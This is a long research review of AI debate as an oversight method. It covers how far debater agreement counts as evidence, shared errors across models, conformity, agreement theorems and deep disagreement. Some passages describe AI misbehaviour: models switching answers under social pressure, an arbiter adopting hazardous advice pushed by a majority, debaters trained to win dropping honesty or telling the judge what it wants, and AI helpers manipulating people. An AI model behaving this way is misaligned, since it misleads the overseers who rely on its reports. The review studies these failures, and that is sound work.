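Suppose a user without an answer key sees both debaters settle on answer X. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly their agreement supports X. It is the probability that they would settle on X if X were right, divided by the probability that they would do so if X were wrong. The user multiplies the prior odds on X by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For comparison, an answer from a witness who is right nine times out of ten on yes-or-no questions has a ratio of 9.

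The likelihood ratio for Disagreement Resolution can be estimated from the verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was right in about 390 of the 619 discussions. Depending on which of the 12 impasses and two rejected agreements it got right, between 376 and 392 of the 607 agreements were on the right answer, or 62–65%. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 1.6 and 1.8, which is weak but real evidence. A user who gave X a 50% chance should raise it to between 62% and 65%, and one who gave it 20% should raise it to about 30%.

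The ratio also varied widely around its average. It was between 3 and 4 for GLM and Kimi on GPQA, but about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, so their agreement on an answer there was a reason to trust it less. A user with a new kind of question would not know which of these cases it resembled.

On real questions, agreements would probably be right less than 62–65% of the time, because the researchers kept only disputes in which one debater was right, and in practice both may be wrong. If both opening answers are wrong in half of all disputes, and the debaters settle on one of the two, only about 32% of agreements would be right.

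The fact that the debaters agreed is even less informative than what they agreed on, because they agreed 98% of the time. Ideally, debaters would reach an impasse when the answer was doubtful, which would warn the user. But only 12 discussions ended in an impasse, compared with more than 200 agreement traps. With so few impasses, the experiment also provides almost no evidence about whether debaters who fail to agree can give a judge a useful crux.

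*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes as a design principle that "consensus is weak evidence under correlated generators". If two agents come from the same base model or similar ones, their agreement should count for almost nothing unless new evidence led them to it and an outsider can confirm the result. *TRACE* assumes this about language models, without a proof or an experiment to support it. The ratio of 1.6 to 1.8 suggests that the principle is slightly too pessimistic, at least for debaters from different companies discussing exam questions.

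### When models make the same mistakes

Agreement is better evidence when two models reach it separately and make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. On a question with ten options, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine options, the models give the same wrong answer on only about 2% of all questions, so an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so an agreed answer is right only 69% of the time.

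*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the general case for consensus on these grounds, but it also describes a "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors.

That floor may be high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the agreed answers in the ten-option example would be right only about 72% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

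Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect among AI judges choosing the better of two responses. They express it as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, so they carried only as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. (This figure describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.)

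Better models still tended to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all much newer than Jiang and colleagues' debaters, were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges who are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent, but on about 5% with that correlation. The three models together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies did not help much, since they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

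Newer debaters would presumably know more and might hold on to right answers better than GPT-4o did. But Disagreement Resolution starts only when the debaters disagree. If both models make the same mistake at first, there is no discussion, and the user sees immediate agreement.

On interpretive questions, agreement among models may make them look more reliable than they are. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the consensus of two human raters. The models also agreed with one another more than the two raters had before settling their differences. The human consensus could be wrong too, but anyone who saw only the models' agreement might have concluded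 that the task was easier than people find it.

### Persuasion or conformity

When a debater changes its answer, the other side may have persuaded it, it may have given in to social pressure, or it might have changed its answer anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) separated these possibilities using five copies of GPT-4o that answered multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

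When asked to reconsider alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another copy's answer when shown only the others' answers, without reasons. They changed another 487 answers only when they read the reasoning, so these changes are the most likely to reflect real persuasion. Of these 487, 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

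When at least one other copy had the right answer, copies with a wrong answer switched to the right one more often than copies with the right answer switched to a wrong one, after adjusting for how many others already agreed with them. But the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies had read one another's reasoning or only reconsidered alone, and the discussion used 57% more text. Jiang and colleagues had no condition in which debaters reconsidered alone, so some of GPT-4o's constant switching in their experiment may have had nothing to do with Claude's arguments.

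A model that changes its answer to match others may not have dropped the reasoning behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out the unstated country, Spain. When three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", the models changed between 8% and 90% of their answers to match, depending on the model. As each model began its new answer, the researchers translated its internal activity into the words it was closest to producing. In three of the four models, the original country (Spain, in this example) was among the top 100 words clearly more often than an unrelated country was. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, this became clear only when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer from it.

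Ni and Zou conclude that stated consensus can overstate agreement. They caution that a model that represents "Spain" does not necessarily believe that the answer is Madrid, and the models also represented the country behind the wrong answer. Their result applies most directly to groups, because a single participant who asserted a wrong answer without giving reasons changed at most 10% of answers. Disagreement Resolution has only two debaters, but they do give reasons.

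Larger groups can turn a slight shared leaning into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Let m be a group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone chooses A to +1 if everyone chooses B. The next round's average is

tanh((J × m + h) / T)

where J is the pull of the others' opinions, h is each member's own leaning, T is the randomness in the models' answers, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose h/T is 0.05, so that 52.5% choose B at first. If J/T is 0.5, support for B levels off at 55%. If J/T is 2, it reaches 97% after five more rounds. The threshold is J/T = 1, above which even a tiny leaning takes over the group.

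The equation describes a very large group, and the change is less abrupt in small ones. But Okawa saw the same pattern in experiments. With little randomness, six copies of GPT-3.5 judging pairs of responses settled within one or two rounds on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's own responses. Groups of different models were less prone to this. An observer who saw only the final 97% could not tell that it began as 52.5%.

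### Testing an agreement

A judge can also give in to a consensus. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 cases in which web sources mixed safe and hazardous advice. Several agents discussed each case, and another model, the arbiter, then decided. When the discussion was neutral, the arbiter never adopted the hazardous advice. When most of the agents were told to argue for it, the arbiter adopted it in 68% of cases with three agents and 100% with five, although the evidence was the same. In a group of five, giving a senior job title to one agent who argued for the hazardous advice was enough to raise the rate to 86%.

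The researchers cut the worst rate to 2% or less by having the arbiter decide from the evidence before it read the discussion, and by removing names, titles and expressions of confidence. When they tested each part separately, the early decision helped most. A judge in Disagreement Resolution could also decide first, instead of reading at the outset that the debaters agree. However, this protects only a judge that can assess the evidence itself. Jiang and colleagues' judges were right about one time in five on their own, so their early decisions would mostly have been wrong.

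Access to the evidence may not be enough either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed of evidence accepted a rumour more than half the time. Adding a judge who could read the original material did not bring the rate below half. Reports that seemed to confirm one another could depend on the same unverified connection.

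Chang and Chang propose several checks on the agreement. One is to rerun the discussion with the speaking order or the roles changed, and to distrust the answer if it comes out different. Another is to measure how much of the debaters' change in confidence came with new evidence. If a debater goes from 30% to 50% confidence after seeing a new calculation, and then to 80% after its opponent repeats the conclusion, only 40% of the change came with new evidence. In the puzzle about making 24, Claude's first switch would fail this test, because GPT-4o had offered only a sum with a number missing. A third check is to give the evidence, without the discussion, to a model from a different family and see whether it reaches the same answer.

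These checks should catch many cases in which one debater conceded without good reason. They would all miss an error that both debaters share with the outside model, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common among the strongest models.

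## Would AI debaters face the same impasses as human experts?

Human experts have disagreed about alignment for years. Jiang and colleagues' debaters agreed at least 96% of the time, but that isn't a fair comparison because they were answering exam questions, which experts don't dispute for years either. To guess how AI debaters would handle the questions that divide experts, we need to know why the experts haven't resolved them.

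Economists and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which two reasoners cannot keep disagreeing. If people fail to meet one of these conditions, that failure may be a cause of their impasses.

### Reasoners who cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give a claim the same probability if three things are true:

1. They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any private information.
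2. They both revise these probabilities by the rules of Bayesian reasoning as they learn things.
3. Their current opinions are common knowledge. Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

The two may have seen quite different evidence, and neither has to reveal it. Aumann notes that for their probabilities to be common knowledge, they only need to tell them to each other and trust each other.

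To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is 70%. Her probability is then 70% in every situation compatible with their common knowledge, whatever her private evidence, so the average over all these situations is also 70%. If Bob's probability q is also common knowledge, the same average must equal q because he started from the same prior, so q is 70%.

Most people start a conversation without common knowledge of each other's opinions. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that such people can reach agreement just by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them after each announcement. For example, suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob are estimating the probability that it is either a 3 or a 4. Alice knows only whether the card is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or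 7–9. Bob knows only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or a 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is a 1.

1. Alice knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2. With a 5 or a 6 he would have said 0, so Alice learns that it is at most 4.
3. Alice already knew this and says 1/3 again. If the card were a 4, she would now be certain of it and would say 1.
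4. Bob concludes that it isn't a 4, and changes his answer to 1/3.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two ideal reasoners can repeat conflicting opinions for any number of turns and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper, *Rational Dialogues*, proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims complete certainty and the next speaker doesn't accept it. So a transcript in which Yudkowsky and Christiano both hold firm doesn't prove that either was irrational.

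Apparent agreement can be temporary too. In one of their examples, two reasoners both answer 1/4 four times, then both switch to 3/4. A protocol that stops as soon as the debaters' answers match, as Disagreement Resolution does, could stop too early.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that such conversations can be fairly short. Aaronson had expected them to take absurdly long, which would have explained why people never finish them. On the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for two people to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. For them to come within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, about 1,000 messages are enough, up to a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows, and each message can be as short as two bits. Working out what to say is much harder, and Aaronson concedes that his procedure for reasoners with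 limited computing power is impractical because it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

These theorems are about agreement, and the agreed answer can be wrong. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for people with a "common and correct prior", but two people can share an incorrect one. One open question listed in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is when the agreed estimate is approximately right.

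Even with a correct prior, the two can agree on an uninformative answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although sharing what they saw would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis point out that such cases are rare. If Bob's coin landed heads 60% of the time, Alice would say 60% after seeing heads and 40% after seeing tails, so Bob could infer her coin from her answer. It would still help debaters to exchange their evidence as well as their conclusions.

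### Which conditions do experts fail?

Aaronson's example shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If the conditions hold, she should expect him to move to 90% on average. By the same reasoning, someone in the Forecasting Research Institute's project who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% should have expected a sceptic who heard this to move to about 25%, but the median sceptic barely moved.

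The participants clearly knew each other's numbers, so a different condition must have failed. Aumann saw that people who respect each other still disagree, which fits badly with his theorem. He suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic biases in reasoning. In that case the second condition would fail, or at least each person would doubt that the other meets it.

Aaronson attributes human disagreement to the failure of the first condition, a common prior. He lists many reasons people disagree, including dishonesty, vagueness, self-deceit and the effort of talking, and asks which is fundamental. A common prior would remove several of them, because it would also determine how to read an ambiguous sentence and how to weigh a piece of evidence. He concludes that it is a mistake to model people as identical reasoners who happened to have different experiences. A Sunday school teacher,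 for example, is partly giving a five-year-old a prior, so the child is not updating one over all possible religions.

The economist John Harsanyi held the opposite view, mentioned in Aumann's paper, that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On Harsanyi's view, a perfect exchange of information would end every factual disagreement between rational people, while on Aaronson's some would remain.

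### What would AI change?

Two AI systems could exchange a thousand messages in an afternoon, so lack of time is the easiest obstacle to remove. But it was probably not the main obstacle for people, since participants in the forecasting project had enough time to understand the opposing arguments well.

Differences in background knowledge may be easier for AI debaters to overcome. Human experts have read different things over several decades and can't put all of it into a conversation, whereas language models have usually been trained on much of the same text and can write a hundred pages of background on request. But some expert knowledge, such as a sense for which experiments tend to fail, is hard to put into words, and a model may be just as unable to explain what it picked up in training. Two copies of a model share this knowledge without explaining it, but the judge doesn't have it.

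Experts who have defended a view in public for years may be reluctant to concede because their reputations are at stake. A copy of a model has no career to protect, but its training can also affect whether it concedes. Models trained on human approval may give in too easily, and a debater trained to win has a stronger incentive to hold out than most human experts do.

Some impasses arise because the two sides are using different concepts, and a careful debater could end some of these quickly. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter brought up NP, which in computer science is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth replied that most real problems, such as choosing the best refrigerator, are outside it. Another commenter objected that he was using "problem" in two senses, because problems in NP are precise mathematical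 questions and choosing a refrigerator isn't. An AI debater should be good at noticing this kind of confusion. It is harder to settle which of two clear concepts fits a case, such as whether advanced AI is more like an invention or an industry.

Different priors are harder still to resolve. At the end of the project, the median sceptic gave AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the median concerned expert gave it 20%. Suppose both then saw evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, agreed on its strength, and applied Bayes' rule correctly. The sceptic would move to 1.2% and the concerned expert to 71%, so they would be further apart in percentage points than before. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would move to 55% and 99.6%. Enough evidence overwhelms the difference in priors, but on questions about future AI systems there may not be enough.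 Better arguments would then have to show that one of the priors was a mistake.

The agreement theorems are about the probability of events, so they don't cover disagreements about what people should want. Wentworth imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best according to his own long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. AI debaters may disagree less about values than people do, but only because developers trained them in similar ways. For example, models in the 2025 experiment described below consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. People who disagree about which matters more would learn little from the models' agreement.

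Debaters who can only talk, whether human or AI, can't settle a question when the evidence they need is missing. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of made-up data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right. AI systems might run the experiment themselves, and this could be a bigger advantage than their skill at arguing. Human debaters rarely run experiments during an argument. But running experiments doesn't help if the missing evidence concerns a system that nobody has built yet.

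### Deep disagreement

Some disputes are about what counts as a reason. In the forecasting project, the two groups disagreed about how much weight to give a long theoretical argument, so further theoretical arguments were unlikely to lead them to agree.

Fogelin (1985) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* that ordinary arguments work because the two sides already share many beliefs, preferences and ways of settling disputes. If two people disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit, they look in the record book. Someone who asks why anyone should trust record books is no longer having an ordinary argument. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between these background commitments, which Fogelin calls framework propositions. It can persist even if both sides are unbiased and consistent and agree on the facts.

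Fogelin's examples are moral. In the abortion debate, people can agree on when a heartbeat begins and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. In the debate over affirmative action, he thinks people disagree underneath about whether groups have moral standing as well as individuals. Fogelin thinks that stating these commitments openly and arguing about them directly fails, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of acting that support one another. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement.

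Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that Fogelin overlooked the option of suspending judgement. He credits Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, with briefly raising this possibility. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally good encyclopedias contradict each other. Both people should suspend judgement until they learn more. They then no longer disagree, although they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same applies to framework propositions, because the total evidence supports such a proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and in each case there is one reasonable attitude for both people to take.

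Feldman's argument requires that a body of evidence justify only one attitude. Harsanyi held a similar view about priors, which Aaronson rejected. Feldman discusses the objection that reasonable people can respond differently to the same evidence. If they can, both sides won't always have to suspend judgement.

His reply is still useful for designing debates. If two experts both answer "nobody can know this yet," a funder has learned something important. Debaters with assigned sides can't give this answer, and Disagreement Resolution doesn't allow it either. Feldman also points out that people sometimes give in to arguments when they shouldn't, so agreement reached through argument isn't necessarily rational. GPT-4o, for example, gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

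Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of reading Fogelin. Epistemologists have mostly taken him to mean that framework principles by their nature can't be argued about, the view Feldman attacks. Argumentation scholars take him to mean that the people who disagree lack common ground. If lack of common ground is the problem, two AI systems with similar training may rarely have deep disagreements with each other, though a human judge could still have one with both of them.

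### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model are the same network with the same training, so they come about as close to a common prior as any two debaters could. If nobody assigns them sides, they will probably give similar answers to a contested question, apart from some randomness. Giving them different documents to read would create a real disagreement. The agreement theorems give some reason to hope that talking would resolve it, but language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. GPT-4o, for instance, often changed its answers when merely asked to reconsider.

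When copies do reach an impasse, it is usually because the experimenters gave them opposite sides. The impasse then shows nothing about how hard the question is. Assigning sides may still be worthwhile. Chang and Chang argue that a model left to itself tends to produce the most familiar reasoning, and that an assigned role can bring out coherent arguments it would otherwise rarely produce.

Removing differences in priors can make debaters agree without resolving the dispute. Two copies of Yudkowsky would have had little to argue about in September 2021, but nobody could have learned from their agreement whether he was right.

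### Do models have positions to defend?

Different models could have different priors, and might reach an impasse, as people do, if they hold on to their positions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested models on questions with no correct answer to score against. They began with 300 questions, including moral dilemmas and disputes such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model became inconsistent.

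Only 145 questions were left. If the models' inconsistencies were unrelated, each model was inconsistent on about 17% of the questions. An impasse between human experts would not last long if one of them changed sides whenever someone rephrased the question.

Before each debate in which the speakers took turns, the researchers let a model choose its side and described the judge to it as someone likely to hold the opposite view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution learned that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often chose to argue against their own view, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge. This suggests that the models would not refuse to give up a position on principle, though it doesn't show that they changed their beliefs, since their task was to persuade the judge and a lawyer might make the same choice.

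The judge in the actual debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The researchers told it to be objective and not to play the character they had described. All four debaters had higher ratings, based on wins and losses, when they defended their own belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying, in the sense of arguing against one's own belief, is harder than refuting a lie.

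A less encouraging explanation is that the judge may have tended to share the debaters' beliefs, as models with similar training might. A debater defending its own belief would then win more often even if it argued no better. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. The researchers think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role in this, but they didn't measure those beliefs.

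Another result fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief, without telling GPT-5-chat which were which. It generally rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

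In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that when copies of one model served as judges, correct minorities gave in more readily than mistaken ones, even when the correct judges had reported more confidence beforehand. Among panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The result for copies differs from the agreement theorems, in which listeners take a confident announcement into account as evidence.

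### Debaters trained to win

Training a debater to win removes the honesty that the agreement theorems rely on. When Alice says 90%, Bob learns something only if she would have said something else with different evidence. A debater who gains by sounding certain will say 90% whatever the evidence, so Bob has no reason to change his estimate, and he would lose the debate if he did. An impasse is then the normal result on both easy and hard questions.

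Such training can still help a judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues, who found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. But that result depends on questions with known answers, and the experts' impasses are over questions that have none.

If trained debaters can choose their answers, they may instead agree from the start on whichever answer the judge rewards. On a question about values or distant risks, that may be the answer the judge already believes. The four models in the 2025 experiment leaned towards the judge's supposed views even without this training. An outsider would then see two very capable systems agree on a question that had divided experts for years, although neither had found a new reason for the answer.

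### Would more capable debaters get further?

AI debaters might get past impasses that stop human experts, since those impasses show only that people haven't found a decisive argument. Even ideal reasoners can disagree for a long time and then suddenly agree. More capable debaters could know all the literature on both sides, notice when a word has two meanings, and build an experiment during the debate. They might also find ways to argue about conflicting priors, for example by showing that a method of choosing base rates has failed on similar past questions.

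The forecasting project, however, suggests that the obstacles AI removes most easily weren't the main ones there. Resolving even one of the best cruxes its participants found would have closed little of the gap between them. The remaining disagreement seemed to come more from different priors combined with a lack of evidence. Without that evidence, two superhuman debaters might have to stop where the humans did. If they debate well, they should at least get there faster and say clearly what is missing.

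A debater might also end a deep disagreement without resolving it by argument. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", which Wittgenstein illustrates with missionaries converting people. If a superhuman debater got the sceptics and the concerned experts to agree, an observer would need to know whether it had found a better argument or had converted them without one.

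Researchers could get some evidence by having AI debaters argue old disputes that have since been settled, using models whose training data ends before the deciding evidence appeared. If the debaters moved towards the right answer when the experts of the time could not, that would be good evidence for the optimists. It would be weaker evidence about disputes over values or questions that evidence never settles.

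## Does a verdict on an unverifiable strategy question carry meaning?

In an invented example, an AI laboratory can afford only one of two safety projects. Project A has a 30% chance of producing a benefit of 10, on whatever scale the laboratory uses, and project B has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 4. Multiplying each benefit by its chance gives 3.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so A is the better choice. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate the choice before a judge, with Alice arguing for A and Bob for B.

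Bob disputes only the 30% chance of success given for A. Alice points out that three of the last ten projects with the same goal as A succeeded. Bob replies that only one of the five projects that used A's method did. Both statements are true. A judge who uses Alice's comparison puts A's chance at 30% and picks A, while a judge who uses Bob's puts it at 20%, which makes A worth 2.0, and picks B, which is worth 2.4. The verdict depends on whether A's chance is above 24%, which neither debater can establish.

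It isn't obvious what a verdict for strategy A would mean, because nobody can look up A's chance of success the way a judge can look up a disputed number in a list.

### Four meanings of "fund A"

| What the verdict means | What would make it wrong | Could anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A really is the better bet | B is the better bet | Rarely, and not from one outcome |
| The judge would still favour A after hearing every further argument | Further argument would change the judge's mind for good | Only by finding that argument |
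| A has a 30% chance of success | Forecasts like this come true much more or less than 30% of the time | Yes, after many forecasts |
| The laboratory will now fund A | The debate broke its own rules | Usually, from the record |

If the verdict is a claim about what is true, the outcome will barely test it. If the laboratory funds A and it fails, that was the more likely result anyway. Even if the laboratory funded both projects and their successes were independent, B would do better than A 42% of the time, A would do better than B 30% of the time, and both would fail 28% of the time. B, the worse bet, would therefore look like the better one more often than A would. Someone who initially thought A's chance of success was equally likely to be 30% or 20% would become 60% confident in the 30% figure if A succeeded, and 47% confident in it if A failed. By the usual statistical standards, it would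 take about 120 projects like A to tell the two rates apart.

It is also debatable whether A has a true probability of success, or whether 30% only describes what someone with particular evidence should expect. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how a person can decide whether to accept an AI's claim by checking details of its argument. Its theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "this conference schedule contains no clashes". "The laboratory should fund A" may not be such a statement.

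A verdict can instead predict what the judge would think after hearing every further argument. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, built a protocol around such predictions in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then writes something meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction, and the first model predicts again. Ideally, the prediction settles at a point where no further argument can shift it.

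An argument that permanently changes the judge's mind would show that such a prediction is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is right, because the next argument might still change the judge's mind. The judge's final opinion might also depend on the order of the arguments, in which case there is no single opinion to predict. And the prediction can be correct even when A is the worse bet, if the judge has a bias in A's favour that no argument removes. The theory of debate mostly supports this kind of verdict, not the more ambitious claim about truth. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by human judgement, so their guarantees don't cover cases where that judgement is mistaken.

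If the judge gives a probability, someone can score it later. One project's outcome can't show that a forecast of 30% is wrong, but the outcomes of a hundred such forecasts can show that they were badly off. Scoring is slow when forecasts are close together, because it takes many outcomes to tell them apart. If A's true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.22, where lower is better. The laboratory also sees only the outcome of the project it funds, so forecasts about rejected projects usually go unscored.

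Expressing a verdict as a number does not make it a forecast in this sense. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes language models that act as traders and move a market price as they add evidence, until the price reflects their collective belief about the truth. Such prices are only opinions until someone compares them with outcomes.

The last possibility is that the verdict settles what to do, as a court's does. People can accept a court's ruling as binding while thinking it got the facts wrong. Such a ruling is faulty if, for example, the judge had a stake in the result or one side had no chance to reply, and an appeal can usually establish that from the record. Courts also have rules about who loses when the evidence is unclear. Zhang and colleagues' protocol has such a rule, rejecting by default any claim that hasn't passed enough checks before time runs out. The laboratory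 could likewise decide to fund B unless Alice shows that A's chance is clearly above 24%.

A laboratory that only needs to choose between two projects could toss a coin, so it needs another reason to hold a debate, such as wanting a record of the objections to each project. If it holds the debate for that reason, it should not later cite the verdict as evidence that project A was the better choice.

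### Taking the question apart

The funding question mixes testable claims with a forecast and a value judgement, and a debate can do different things for each.

The judge can test Bob's statement that only one of five projects using A's method succeeded. Suppose Alice replies that two of the four failures ran out of money before anyone had tried the method. The judge can check this in the project reports. If she is right, the record is one success in three, and Bob can't restore his 20% by arguing more skilfully. A debate can settle this part as reliably as it settles which version of a library a company uses.

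A debate can improve the forecast by removing mistakes, but it can't replace the forecast with a fact or settle how much three old projects reveal about a new one. Suppose the judge is still undecided between 20% and 30% and uses 25%, so A wins by 2.5 to 2.4. A verdict of "fund A" doesn't show how close this was. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly tested AI judges on 29 tasks and similarly found that making a judge choose between two answers can overstate the evidence that one is better. The laboratory would learn more if the judge also reported its 25% estimate and the 24% threshold at which the verdict changes.

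The laboratory can use the same numbers to calculate what resolving the dispute would be worth. If it thinks 30% and 20% are equally likely to be right, choosing now gives an expected 2.5. Learning the right figure first would raise that to 2.7, because the laboratory would fund A for 3.0 half the time and B for 2.4 the other half. A pilot study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 0.2, about a twelfth of what the laboratory expects from its whole grant.

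The benefit ratings of 10 and 4 depend partly on a value judgement. Perhaps A would help detect deception in future systems, while B would reduce the misuse of present ones. Someone who rates B's benefit at 6 gets 3.6 for B and prefers it even if A's chance is 30%. Someone who cares most that the money achieves something may prefer B for its 60% chance alone. A debate can clarify what each project would do and for whom, or show a funder that their ratings conflict with choices they made last year. If two funders still disagree after that, they may have a deep disagreement, and a judge who picks a side adds only a third opinion.

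### True answers and good choices

Julian Michael, who ran some of the 2023 debate experiments with hidden texts, rejects the argument that truthfulness is all that alignment requires in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. According to this argument, debate makes AI systems truthful, and people can ask a truthful system what the right thing to do is. Michael calls the argument a motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then acting as if one had established an ambitious one.

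One claim about supervision methods such as debate is that they will reach any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful human would reach. A more ambitious claim is that they will also give true answers about what someone should do. Michael thinks the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because nobody knows how to provide the feedback that would train a system to give such answers.

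The "specification gap" is the difference between what people ask for and what they want. The laboratory's director might ask which project has the higher expected benefit and be told correctly that it is A, when the director wanted something usable before the next model comes out. The "idealization gap" is the difference between what people want and what they would want if they understood the situation and themselves better. The director may want A mainly because it sounds exciting, and would regret this on reflection. Ideally, a wiser version of the director would give the feedback, but no such person is available.

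Letting the director judge the debates would help with the first gap but create another problem. Debaters need to know what someone values to know which arguments matter to them, and people value different things, so Michael doubts that one debater could serve everyone. He proposes having an AI help people work out what they want before they write a request. The test would be whether they later think the new request is better. When an audience member asked how anyone would know that it really was better, he conceded that an AI could manipulate a person into thinking so. He hopes researchers can identify the conditions in which this happens and avoid them.

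The criticism seems right, and it also applies to human advisers. It does not apply to the factual parts of the funding question, since a director with confused priorities can still learn from a debate how many earlier projects ran out of money.

### Two experts who disagree

The judge also needs an estimate of A's chance, and Alice and Bob both know more about it than the judge does. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a human version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and lists five sources of evidence:

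1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. whether additional experts agree with one of them;
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal credentials;
4. evidence of their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Two copies of one model have the same training, the same track record and the same incentive to win, so a judge can't use any of these to choose between them. The judge can only compare what they say.

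Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an argument. The novice may follow it and see that it is sound, as the judge can with the abandoned projects. If the argument is too technical, the novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply can come from practice at debating instead of knowledge. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks an expert's manner is an especially poor guide wherever people pay well for a convincing one. Training debaters to win a judge's approval creates the same incentive to seem convincing. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to appear more expert than real experts every time, unless the experts can debate too.

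Two copies of a model should be about equally polished, so if one of them can't answer an objection, that suggests its side is weaker. But that side could also be harder to argue for in a short exchange. A case built on three old projects is easier to state than one built on a general sense of where the field is going, whichever is right.

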